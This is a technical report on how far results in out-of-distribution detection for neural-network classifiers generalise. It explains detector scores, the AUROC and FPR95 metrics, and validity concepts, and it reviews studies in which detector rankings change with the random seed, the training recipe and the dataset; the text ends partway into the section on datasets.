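# How far out-of-distribution detection results generalise beyond their original experiments

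## What does an out-of-distribution detection experiment measure, and what is external validity?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. It is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns one of its known classes to every input. Suppose an image classifier is trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, bird and truck. Given a picture from SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street, the classifier will still output one of the ten classes, often with a probability close to 1. In this example, the CIFAR-10 photographs are the in-distribution (ID) data and the house numbers are the OOD data. A detector is an extra rule for deciding which of the two a new picture comes from.

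Statisticians have long studied a related problem, outlier or anomaly detection, which means finding unusual points in a body of data, often without labels or a trained classifier. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the newer term "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Earlier work on anomalies had often relied on poor or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel instead used existing public datasets, with one serving as the OOD test for another, and most later experiments have done the same.

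The experimenter therefore decides what counts as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that tests about 40 methods under common rules, classes a picture as OOD if its true class is not among the classifier's classes. A blurred picture of a dog is still ID for a classifier that recognises dogs, even if no training picture was blurred. The benchmark also splits OOD data into near-OOD, which closely resemble the ID data, and far-OOD, which do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, photographs of bottles and apples are near-OOD, while house numbers and textures are far-OOD.

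### From an input to a score

Every detector discussed here computes a score S(x) for an input x and compares it with a threshold. Conventions differ, but in this report a high score means that x looks like ID data. The detector accepts x if S(x) reaches the threshold and rejects it as OOD otherwise. Researchers usually set the threshold using ID data alone, so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. Detectors differ in how they compute the score, but most are post-hoc, meaning that they compute it from an already trained classifier without retraining it.

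Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability as their score, which is the largest probability a classifier assigns to any class. The classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The score is a poor direct measure of confidence, since a network for handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. It works as a detector only because real digits tend to score even higher.

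Dividing by the sum throws away the overall size of the logits. Logits of 10, 2 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 5, −3 and −3, with about 0.999 for the leading class. The maximum logit detector skips the division and uses the largest logit itself, 10 or 5. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of them near-duplicates. A photograph that fits two similar classes equally well gets a top probability of about one half, so the softmax detector may reject it even though it resembles the training images.

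The energy score uses all the logits at once. In its simplest form it is log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)), where z₁ to zₖ are the logits for the k classes. Strictly, this is the negative energy, used so that a high score still means ID. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, illustrate it with one CIFAR-10 photograph and one house number. The top softmax probabilities were almost the same, at 1.0 and 0.99, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. They also show that the logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be higher for ID inputs, so the subtraction cancels part of the signal. The energy score remains a common starting point. *TriScore* (2026) builds on it by first subtracting each class's average logit on ID data, because some classes get large logits even when the evidence for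 them is no stronger.

ODIN, introduced in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), keeps the softmax but changes its inputs. It divides the logits by a temperature, which may be as high as 1,000, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. The shift tends to raise that probability more for ID images than for OOD images, which widens the gap between them.

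Other detectors ignore the logits and measure distances between features, the numbers inside the network that represent an input. The Mahalanobis detector from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) treats the features of each class as a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre μ and a spread C that all classes share. The score for features h is −(h − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(h − μ), where μ is the centre of the nearest class. This is the negative of a squared distance that gives more weight to directions in which the training data vary little.

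The bell shape is an assumption, and in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) found that the features they tested failed a standard test for it. Their k-nearest-neighbours detector doesn't make this assumption. It rescales each feature vector to length one, finds the distance to the k-th closest training example (k was 50 for CIFAR-10), and classifies the input as OOD if that distance is large. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) applies the same rule and sets the threshold from the sorted distances within the reference data, so that a chosen fraction of that data exceeds it.

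Local outlier factor comes from the older tradition and needs neither a classifier nor labels. In *LOF*, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues compare the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours. The factor is close to 1 deep inside a cluster and grows as the density around a point falls relative to that around its neighbours, so here a high value means an outlier. Because the comparison is local, a point just outside a tight cluster can have a high factor even if points in a looser cluster are normally that far apart.

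### Turning scores into results

AUROC is the chance that a random ID input gets a more ID-like score than a random OOD input, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose four ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and three OOD inputs score 0.75, 0.5 and 0.4, with higher scores being more ID-like. The OOD scores of 0.5 and 0.4 are below all four ID scores, which makes eight pairs in the right order. The OOD score of 0.75 is below only 0.9 and 0.8, which adds two more. Ten of the twelve possible pairs are therefore in the right order, giving an AUROC of 83%.

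A working detector needs a threshold, which AUROC does not use. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only four ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all four, so the threshold is 0.6. At that threshold the detector accepts one of the three OOD inputs, the one at 0.75, so FPR95 is 33%.

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) point out in *No True State-of-the-Art?* that some papers use "FPR95" for the reverse quantity, the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the seven scores above, catching all three OOD inputs means wrongly rejecting the ID inputs at 0.7 and 0.6, so FPR95 under this definition is 50%. AUROC stays the same whichever group one calls positive.

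The two measures can rank detectors differently. Liu and colleagues report that, on one CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the OOD data, energy has a lower FPR95 than softmax (35.6% against 48.5%) but also a slightly lower AUROC (91.0% against 91.9%). FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, while AUROC averages over all thresholds. Neither depends on how common OOD inputs are in use, though that frequency strongly affects the number of false alarms.

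### What goes into a configuration

A result such as "AUROC is 91%" is specific to a configuration, the full set of choices behind it. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test involves many such choices. The ID data are 50,000 training images and 9,000 test images. The OOD data come from six other collections, with 1,203 images removed from one and 1,305 from another because their content overlapped with the ID classes. The model is a ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, and the training recipe specifies 100 passes through the data, a learning rate, a batch size and a penalty on large weights. The published figure averages three training runs, each with a different random seed. Many detectors also have settings, which Zhang and colleagues choose using held-out images from classes that do not appear in the test. They also choose the metric and average it over all the datasets in the near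 or far group.

Some of these choices look like housekeeping, but they move the numbers. Three of the papers above tested the maximum softmax probability, which has no settings to tune, on CIFAR-10 against house numbers:

| Source | Network | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | ResNet, 34 layers | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| Sun and colleagues | ResNet, 18 layers | 59.7% | 91.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Wide ResNet | 48.5% | 91.9% |

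Even with the same detector and the same two datasets, the share of house numbers the detector misses ranges from about a half to two thirds, while AUROC varies by only two points. Results for ODIN, which does have settings, differ far more, with an FPR95 of 13% in Lee and colleagues' paper and 54% in Sun and colleagues'. Tuning may explain part of this gap, since Zhang and colleagues list Lee and colleagues' study among those that used test samples to choose settings. The networks also differ, and we cannot separate the two causes from the published numbers.

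### Kinds of validity

The terms for discussing how far such a result generalises come from the social sciences. In 1957 the psychologist Donald Campbell separated two questions about an experiment. Internal validity concerned whether the treatment made a difference in that specific instance, and external validity "to what populations, settings, and variables can this effect be generalized". In 1979 Campbell and Thomas Cook added construct validity, which concerns the step from the particulars of a study to the general concept they stand for, and statistical conclusion validity, which concerns whether treatment and outcome vary together. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), who trace this history in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, keep all four kinds, slightly reformulated, and insist that validity belongs to inferences and not to designs. On that view a benchmark is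 neither valid nor invalid, and one table of results may support a narrow conclusion but not a broad one.

In a comparison of detectors, the "treatment" is swapping one detector for another. Sun and colleagues ran two detectors on the same trained network and found an average FPR95 of 29.2% for nearest neighbours and 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance. Since nothing else differed, the inference that the detector caused the gap on that network has good internal validity. Liang and colleagues' comparison of ODIN with plain softmax has weaker internal validity because they tuned ODIN for each OOD dataset on 1,000 images from that dataset, which the softmax score did not use. The tuning may not have decided the outcome, though. Tajwar and colleagues ran both detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, and ODIN had the higher AUROC on 14 of them whether or not it could use OOD samples for tuning.

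Construct validity fails when a test measures something other than what it is meant to measure. Shadish and colleagues open with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was reacting to unintended cues from the people asking. OOD tests contain unintended cues too. Zhang and colleagues exclude two popular sets of shrunken photographs because the resizing left obvious artefacts, which a detector can use to score well without recognising any new class. Their own benchmark has a subtler problem. They decide which data are near-OOD for CIFAR-10 by looking at the content of the images, but for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, they decide by how badly detectors perform. That near-OOD data are harder to detect is therefore a finding for CIFAR-10 but very nearly true by definition for ImageNet.

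External validity concerns whether an effect persists when circumstances vary. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (2002), Shadish, Cook and Campbell argue that most causes work only as part of a larger set of conditions, and that investigators rarely know all of them. Their example is Endostatin, a drug that shrank tumours in a Boston laboratory in the 1990s. Other researchers could not reproduce the effect, even with samples shipped from Boston, until they went there and learned how to store, handle and inject the drug. A detector's formula is a little like the shipped sample, because other researchers can easily reuse it but may not reproduce the training recipe that shaped the features.

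A result can generalise from a sample to the population it came from, or to a different population. Three ResNet-18s trained from random seeds are a sample of all the ResNet-18s that the same recipe could produce, and we can use ordinary statistics to estimate how far their average is likely to be from the average of that population. Generalising to a different population, such as from ResNet-18s to another type of network or from photographs to medical scans, requires either a test in the new setting or an argument that the differences do not affect the result, however many seeds were used.

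Occasionally, simple arithmetic can extend a result to a new mixture of OOD sources without another experiment, provided the mixture is known. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one in-distribution and one OOD input, that the detector orders correctly, so the AUROC against a mixture is the weighted average of the AUROCs against each source. On Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, Mahalanobis distance scores 97.8% against house numbers and 69.6% against photographs of places, while nearest neighbours scores 95.5% and 89.9%. If nine in ten OOD inputs are house numbers, the two detectors tie at about 95%. If nine in ten are places, nearest neighbours leads by 90% to 72%. This calculation can't be done for a kind of image the study never included, and commonly used OOD datasets are not a random sample from any defined population of unfamiliar inputs.

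### Levels, rankings and relations

How far a result generalises also depends on the kind of claim. A paper may claim a level ("AUROC is 95%"), a ranking ("detector A beats detector B") or a relation ("more accurate classifiers make better detectors"). A level depends on everything in the configuration. A ranking depends only on the sign of a difference, so it holds under any change that shifts both detectors by a similar amount, but can fail when the change affects one much more than the other, which statisticians call an interaction. A relation depends on how results line up across many models or datasets, and it can break when the detector changes or an unusual model is added.

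In Liang and colleagues' experiments, error rates changed with the training data, but the ranking of the methods did not. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, and cropped pictures from another collection as the OOD data, softmax missed 34.7% of OOD images and ODIN missed 4.3%. When they trained the same type of network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures rose to 67.8% and 17.3%. Relying on the 4.3% figure would have meant underestimating ODIN's new error rate by a factor of four, but ODIN still clearly outperformed softmax.

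Rankings of detectors can also fail to generalise, sometimes even when performance levels barely change. The reversal between energy and softmax above took place within one point of AUROC. Other reversals are larger. Lee and colleagues reported that Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN "in all tested cases". In Sun and colleagues' table, which includes OOD datasets that Lee and colleagues did not use, Mahalanobis distance is the best of six detectors on house numbers but the worst on photographs of places, where ODIN leads it by 21 points.

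One method may also beat another in two experiments, but by very different margins. Hendrycks and colleagues found that maximum logit beat softmax by 0.14 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10, and by almost ten points on average for a network trained to recognise types of scene. Much of that average comes from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC was 72% with softmax and 98% with maximum logit. On real photographs of unfamiliar scenes, the figures were 61% and 64%. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports the opposite order, with a softmax score that has an adjustable temperature and was devised for models that match images with text generally separating ID from OOD inputs better than the maximum logit does.

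Claims that one quantity rises with another are the most tempting to generalise, because they sound like laws. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on 200 ImageNet classes with seven recipes. With softmax scoring, near-OOD detection improves almost in step with the networks' accuracy, and the most accurate network, at 87.3%, is also the best detector. The same network is the worst of the seven with ASH, a detector that discards most of an input's activations before scoring it. Without that network, the ASH results rise with accuracy much as the softmax results do. These results suggest that detection improves with accuracy, but seven recipes are too few to establish it.

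Other studies also support the idea that OOD data are harder to detect the more they resemble the ID data. Liang and colleagues found this pattern across image collections, using a statistical measure of similarity. Hendrycks and Gimpel found it in text. Their part-of-speech tagger, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, separated newspaper text from tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but from blog posts, which are closer to newspaper style, with only 61%. However, Zhang and colleagues report the reverse for networks trained on CIFAR-100, where the softmax detector had an AUROC of 80.3% on near-OOD data and 77.8% on far-OOD data. On the same networks, a variant of the Mahalanobis detector followed the expected order, with 80.2% for near and 82.9% for far, so how hard inputs are to detect depends on the detector as well as the data.

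## Does a result survive retraining the same kind of model?

Retraining a network from a new random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images, is one of the smallest changes an experimenter can make. Classification accuracy usually stays almost the same, but until about 2022 hardly anyone had checked whether detection results did too.

### Changing only the seed

Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (*Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, 2023) trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times and a MobileNet, a smaller type of image network, on CIFAR-100 ten times, changing only the random seed. They ran seven detectors on every network, including two versions of local outlier factor with different distance measures. For OOD data, they used the SVHN images of house numbers and the CIFAR dataset that the network was not trained on.

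Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points for both types of network. Detection was much less stable. These are the AUROC results for the ten ResNets, with standard deviations in brackets and the gap between the best and worst run beside them:

| Detector | House numbers | Gap | CIFAR-100 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 85.8% (1.1) | 3.3 | 85.9% (0.4) | 1.3 |
| Maximum logit | 84.4% (1.5) | 4.8 | 87.7% (0.4) | 1.3 |
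| Energy | 84.3% (1.5) | 4.8 | 87.8% (0.4) | 1.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 78.3% (6.3) | 23.0 | 63.9% (6.8) | 21.5 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 76.8% (14.9) | 50.0 | 64.3% (7.7) | 24.1 |
| Local outlier factor, Euclidean | 83.0% (7.0) | 27.8 | 60.2% (3.8) | 13.1 |
| Local outlier factor, cosine | 70.8% (6.3) | 22.4 | 57.8% (3.4) | 9.1 |

On house numbers, k-nearest neighbours was the best of the seven detectors with one seed and the worst with another, so a researcher who trained only one network could honestly have reported either result.

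The instability across the ten runs probably isn't due to a single bad network. The table alone leaves that possibility open, because nine runs at 82% and one at 32% would give the same 50-point gap and almost exactly the same mean and standard deviation. But the supplement by Szyc and colleagues also covers the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, where the same ten networks have a standard deviation of 19 points and a gap of 47. If one network caused that gap and the other nine were similar, the standard deviation would be only 14.

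Some rankings were the same on all ten networks. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, energy always came first, maximum logit second and softmax third.

### Other small changes to training

Two networks called "ResNet" can differ, because programmers adapt the design for small images in different ways. Szyc and colleagues trained three public versions with 101 or 110 layers, which reached accuracies between 92.9% and 94.5%. With house numbers as the OOD data, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 89.0% on one version, 80.1% on another and 70.1% on the third. They trained each version only once, so the seed may account for some of this gap. But the maximum logit's AUROC varied by less than 5 points across ten seeds on a similar network, so most of the 19-point gap probably comes from differences in the code. The AUROC of k-nearest neighbours ranged from 88.9% to 93.6%, a difference that the seed alone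 could easily explain.

Results also depend on when training stops. Late in training, accuracy stayed nearly flat between passes through the data, while AUROC on house numbers fluctuated enough to change the ranking of the detectors. AUROC on the other CIFAR collection fluctuated less, and their ranking did not change. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) describes a similar problem in text, where Mahalanobis scores differed between saved checkpoints of the same model. Most earlier work on text had ranked detectors on a single model, so the study used more than one seed and several checkpoints, saved between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps.

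Szyc and colleagues also pooled the training and test images and randomly re-split them ten times. Accuracy again varied by half a point or less. On the MobileNets, the gap between the best and worst AUROC on house numbers exceeded 10 points for every detector and reached 23 for softmax.

The choice of SVHN test images hardly mattered. SVHN has far more images than the test needed, so the same trained network was tested on a hundred random draws of 10,000 images. AUROC varied by about one point, and the detectors stayed in nearly the same order. Sampling theory would predict this, since 10,000 images are plenty for estimating an average over one collection. A narrow error bar calculated from the test images can therefore be badly misleading, because it describes how precisely one network was measured and leaves out how much a retrained network would differ.

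For the text experiment, Szyc and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model that turns a passage into a list of features, on news stories about world affairs, sport and business. They used science and technology stories as the OOD data. Over eight seeds, accuracy averaged 97.5% with a standard deviation of 0.1. The softmax detector's AUROC averaged 71%, but its best and worst runs differed by 36 points.

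Logits were a more stable basis for detection than features in the ResNet table, but not consistently in the same paper's other experiments. On BERT, softmax had a standard deviation of 11.8 points and Mahalanobis distance only 2.6. When the MobileNets' training data changed, softmax was again less stable on house numbers than k-nearest neighbours (7.8 points against 4.3). For BERT, a plausible reason is that all eight runs began from the same pre-trained model, so their features started out identical and only the final layer was new.

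### Are these spreads larger than the gains in published papers?

New detectors have often been accepted on the basis of small improvements. Szyc and colleagues cite the Mahalanobis detector, which led ODIN by about 2.5 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10, and ViM, which combines features with logits and led the next best method on ImageNet by 0.2 to 4 points. In the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, the top detector was sometimes only 0.1 points ahead. Such gains look like noise beside a spread of 20 or 50 points.

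That comparison is a little unfair to the published papers, however. When two detectors score the same networks, whether one's lead survives retraining depends on how much the difference between them varies, and this can be far less than the variation in either one. In an extreme case, with ResNets and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, energy led maximum logit by an average of only 0.03 points, while each detector's own AUROC varied by 1.3 points across seeds. Energy was still ahead all ten times, because the two scores rose and fell together. The lead survived retraining, though it is too small to have practical value. A one-point gain may be equally dependable between two closely related detectors and meaningless between, say, softmax and k-nearest neighbours. Readers can't tell which from a paper that tested one network, or from one that gives only a separate mean and standard deviation for each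 detector.

Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how much chance affects which detector comes first. In a common design, researchers treat some classes of a dataset as known and the rest as OOD, then average the results over up to five random divisions. Kirchheim and colleagues ran 1,000 such trials on each of several image datasets with a ResNet-18. They then drew five results per detector, noted which detector had the highest average, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. ODIN usually won most often, but two other methods also had a substantial chance of coming first: temperature scaling, which is ODIN without the pixel shifts, and OpenMax, which adds an extra "other" class. All three usually beat plain softmax on AUROC, so five trials were enough to separate good detectors from weaker ones,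 but not to rank the good ones. Some of the variation came from the choice of classes rather than from retraining, though a separate test on handwritten digits, with 100 seeds per division, found large differences even when the classes stayed the same.

How many networks an experiment needs depends heavily on the detector. Zhang and colleagues used three in their CIFAR-10 test. If results on house numbers varied between networks as they did for Szyc and colleagues, the average over three networks would have a standard error of about 0.6 points for softmax and 8.6 points for k-nearest neighbours. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take five networks for softmax and almost 900 for k-nearest neighbours.

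Sharing networks saves a lot of computing, but it makes results from different papers less independent. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) notes that the CIFAR-10 benchmark specifies three pre-trained classifiers. Its detector contains another network that starts from random weights, so the study repeated the test with five seeds for that network but kept the same three classifiers. Ten papers that use these classifiers do not provide thirty independent runs. If the classifiers happen to suit a detector, all ten papers will report that it works well.

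### Why equally accurate networks detect differently

Training a classifier determines the boundaries between classes, but much of the geometry that detectors use can still vary. The last layer computes the logits as z = Wh + b, where h is the feature vector, W is a matrix of weights and b is a constant for each class. The training loss depends on h only through z. A large ResNet has 2,048 features. With ten classes, W has ten rows, so at least 2,038 independent directions in feature space have no effect on the logits. Two networks can therefore give every training image the same logits but place the images at very different distances from one another in feature space.

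Suppose two networks differ only in that one's first feature is twice as large and the weights applied to it are half as large. Their logits are identical, but the larger feature contributes more to any ordinary distance, so the nearest neighbours may change. Mahalanobis distance is unaffected because it divides by the spread of the training data, which doubles along with the feature. That may be partly why it varied less than k-nearest neighbours on house numbers. It still varied by 23 points, so rescaling can't be the only cause of the variation.

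Szyc and colleagues suggest a statistical cause for this instability. A classifier only has to tell the known classes apart, whereas a detector based on distance or density has to model where each class lies. On CIFAR-10 it must do this from 5,000 images per class in about 2,000 dimensions, which is very few images for the purpose. They did not test this explanation, for example by shrinking the feature space and checking whether the results became more stable.

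It also can't explain why softmax was so unstable on BERT. Training controls the logits only for inputs like the training data, which is probably another reason results vary between training runs for every detector. No term in the loss covers house numbers or science stories, so networks with similar outputs on the known classes can have different outputs on these.

### Changing the training recipe

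Engineers usually choose a training recipe to raise accuracy, whereas seeds and data splits are arbitrary. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is the largest controlled study of how the recipe affects detection. It tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet. The eight OOD test sets fell into four categories: near, far, "extreme" (pictures of digits and clothing) and synthetic images.

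One network followed the original ResNet recipe, the baseline. Fifteen were trained adversarially, on images altered to mislead them. Another 22 used augmentation, meaning altered copies of the training images, and seven learned their features by contrastive or self-supervised methods, most of which need no labels at that stage. Ten used recipes that combine many tricks to maximise accuracy, and the last kept some of its filters at random values. Krumpl and colleagues retuned the detectors' settings for each network, so a detector's poor result can't be explained simply by settings chosen for a different recipe.

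They then used an analysis of variance to split the variation in AUROC among its sources. In the table, the "Detector" row covers differences between detectors averaged over all the other factors, and the rows with "×" are interactions between factors.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.2% |
| Network × detector | 21.1% |
| Network | 9.7% |
| Network × detector × category | 8.7% |
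| Detector | 7.1% |
| Detector × category | 5.3% |
| Network × category | 3.4% |
| Remainder | 10.6% |

The four rows that involve the detector matter most for choosing one. Together they account for 42% of the variation. Only a sixth of that 42% comes from some detectors being consistently better than others, while half comes from the interaction between detector and network, meaning that the differences between detectors change from one network to another. A comparison on a single network cannot separate these two effects.

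The exact shares depend on which datasets and networks Krumpl and colleagues included. The share due to the interaction between network and detector rises to about a third of the total without the near-OOD sets, on which nearly all detectors do badly, and falls to 17% without the far-OOD sets. Including fewer heavily adversarial networks would presumably change the shares too.

Each recipe is also represented by a single trained network, so the interaction includes any effect of the random seed. The weakest "adversarial" recipe offers a rough check, because it leaves the images unchanged and so amounts to ordinary training. Its AUROC, averaged over all detectors and test sets, was 88.9%, against 89.1% for the baseline. This suggests that the seed has little effect on the averages, though individual detectors may have shifted by more.

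### Do better classifiers make better detectors?

Across Zhang and colleagues' seven recipes, detection seemed to improve with accuracy, at least for some detectors. The best-known evidence for this link comes from an earlier paper, *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021), which studied a close relative of OOD detection in which the unfamiliar inputs come from new classes. Vaze and colleagues trained a small network with three methods on standard image datasets and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC. But they calculated this correlation across different datasets. Both numbers are lower on harder datasets, so the correlation would be strong even if improving a classifier on any one dataset did nothing for detection.

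Their ImageNet experiment avoids this problem by keeping the training classes fixed and varying the network. Across several types of network, the correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.88 for unfamiliar classes that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for classes that did not. Within the ResNet family it was at least 0.99 for both. Vaze and colleagues also trained for longer on a reduced version of ImageNet, with better augmentation and softened training labels, and detection improved along with accuracy.

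They also gave a theoretical argument. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that it is right 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. With unlimited data, the usual training loss would produce a calibrated classifier, so more accurate classifiers should tend to be better calibrated. A well-calibrated classifier has low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, and it is always wrong about an unknown class, so it should have low confidence there too. This last step is weak because calibration describes how confidence relates to errors on inputs from the known classes, and a classifier can be perfectly calibrated on those while being highly confident about all other inputs.

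Krumpl and colleagues' networks share one design and one training set, so they allow a stricter test. As accuracy rose towards the baseline's 76.2%, AUROC tended to rise too, with a rank correlation of 0.38. The correlation was −0.08 above the baseline and 0.04 over all 56 networks. Squaring these correlations, accuracy rank accounts for 14% of the variation in AUROC rank up to the baseline, and less than 1% above it or overall. All three correlations are statistically significant, but even very weak correlations can be when the calculation treats thousands of combinations of network, detector and test data as separate observations.

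The rising part comes almost entirely from adversarial training, which in its strongest form cut accuracy to 55%. Krumpl and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and detection within the other families of training recipes. The overall correlation of 0.38 therefore mostly reflects one kind of training that damages both classification and detection, and is poor evidence that raising accuracy by other means would improve detection.

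Pooling results from every detector and every kind of OOD data also makes the correlation coefficients look weaker than the underlying pattern. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* lists an average AUROC for each network, and correlating those averages with accuracy gives 0.96 for the 15 adversarially trained networks and −0.58 for the 27 networks at or above baseline accuracy. Average AUROC therefore rises fairly clearly with accuracy in the first group and falls fairly clearly in the second. But someone with one network, one detector and one source of unfamiliar inputs still faces the variation that averaging removes, so accuracy is almost useless to them for predicting detection performance.

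A training recipe's effect on the features seems to matter far more for detection than the accuracy it reaches, so the fall does not show that accuracy itself does harm. Eight of the networks have accuracies between 77.4% and 77.7%, but their average AUROC ranges from 79.0% to 89.7%. The best of the eight used AugMix, which blends several altered copies of the same image, and it beat the baseline on both accuracy and detection.

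Higher accuracy can directly improve OOD detection, but the effect is small. Softmax tends to confuse misclassified ID inputs with OOD inputs. Across the networks, Krumpl and colleagues found that its AUROC was 90.7% when they counted only correctly classified ID images and 67.7% when they counted only misclassified ones. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by each group's share of the ID images. If accuracy rose by five points and nothing else changed, 5% of the ID images would move from the misclassified group to the correctly classified one, and AUROC would rise by 5% of the 23-point difference, or about 1.2 points. The same rise in accuracy would barely change the AUROC of GRAM, which compares patterns of activity at several depths of the network, because its figures for the two groups were almost identical.

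### Which recipes hurt which detectors

Three training recipes cause some of the clearest damage to detection. MixUp trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the patch's size. TorchVision 2, a recipe from a widely used software library, combines both with stronger augmentation, softened labels and averaging of the network's weights over the course of training. The table gives each network's accuracy, its average AUROC over all detectors and test sets, and the FPR95 of two detectors on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs.

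| Recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.2% | 89.1% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct clips unusually high activations in the last set of features before computing a score. In ordinary networks, ID images produce a fairly constant average activation across features, while OOD images produce a lower and more erratic one, and ReAct relies on this pattern. On the baseline network, it misses about half as many OOD images as the maximum logit does. With TorchVision 2, the pattern largely disappears and ReAct misses more than the maximum logit. ReAct's published advantage was real, but it depended on this pattern, which its inventors had no particular reason to vary.

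The maximum logit also becomes a worse detector, for a related reason. Training on blended and softened labels makes a network less likely to produce very large logits, so the highest scores for ID images fall closer to those for OOD images. The features shrink as well. In the TorchVision 2 network, their total variance is about a quarter of the baseline's, and features close to zero are over a hundred times as common. Krumpl and colleagues found that performance dropped less for detectors based on distances or on statistical summaries of the features, such as k-nearest neighbours and GRAM.

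Other experiments with MixUp gave similar results. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) reports that MixUp lowered AUROC by 3.6 points for softmax, 15.3 for energy and 21.0 for ODIN, but raised it by 2.5 for k-nearest neighbours. The paper mainly promotes a new method, which gained more from MixUp than any other, but that is no obvious reason to doubt the differences among the older detectors. Szyc and colleagues found a larger difference when they varied augmentation on CIFAR-10. With MixUp, Mahalanobis distance and softmax both had an AUROC of 89% on house numbers, but energy had 29%, meaning that it usually gave the house numbers the more ID-like score. This was a single run, and accuracy also differed between the recipes. Still, three groups of researchers have found that MixUp harms scores based on the size of the logits more than scores based on distance,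 so this interaction is better supported than most rankings of detectors.

No detector was best in every case. SCALE, which rescales activations, had the best average rank across the 56 networks, but it was only 5.2 out of 21, so about four others beat it on average. Its results varied widely between training recipes. GRAM had an average rank of 6.5 and was steadier, with an AUROC on average 1.7 points below its result on the baseline network. Krumpl and colleagues consider the leading detectors on existing benchmarks a reasonable choice for a network trained in the ordinary way. For one trained with heavy augmentation or softened labels, they recommend distance-based or statistical detectors, or a fresh test on that network.

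That advice rests mainly on one network design and one set of training images. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. These classified images more accurately than the baseline ResNet but were no better at out-of-distribution detection. Detectors that reshape activations again did badly, while distance-based ones still worked. Each transformer was trained with a different recipe, and four networks are too few to show how training recipe and network design interact.

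Krumpl and colleagues kept the network's design and size fixed and changed the training, which also leaves part of Vaze and colleagues' claim untested. Members of the ResNet family differ mainly in size, and their near-perfect correlation may well hold for larger networks trained in the same way. Detection could improve with network size and still get worse when the same network is trained with a more aggressive recipe. Separating the two effects would take an experiment that combines several sizes with several recipes and trains each combination from several seeds.

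## Does the best detector on one dataset stay best on another?

Anyone who picks a detector from a published table usually has different classes, images and unfamiliar inputs from those in the published experiment. They therefore need the ranking to hold on new data, as well as after retraining the network or changing its training recipe for the same task.

### Sixteen pairs of datasets

In 2021, Tajwar and colleagues trained ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN's house numbers and tested each network against five or six other image datasets, for a total of 16 ID-OOD pairs. They compared softmax, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance on the same networks, without letting any detector use OOD examples. They saw no principled way to choose the size of ODIN's pixel shifts without such examples, so they turned the shifts off and kept only its division of the logits by 1,000.

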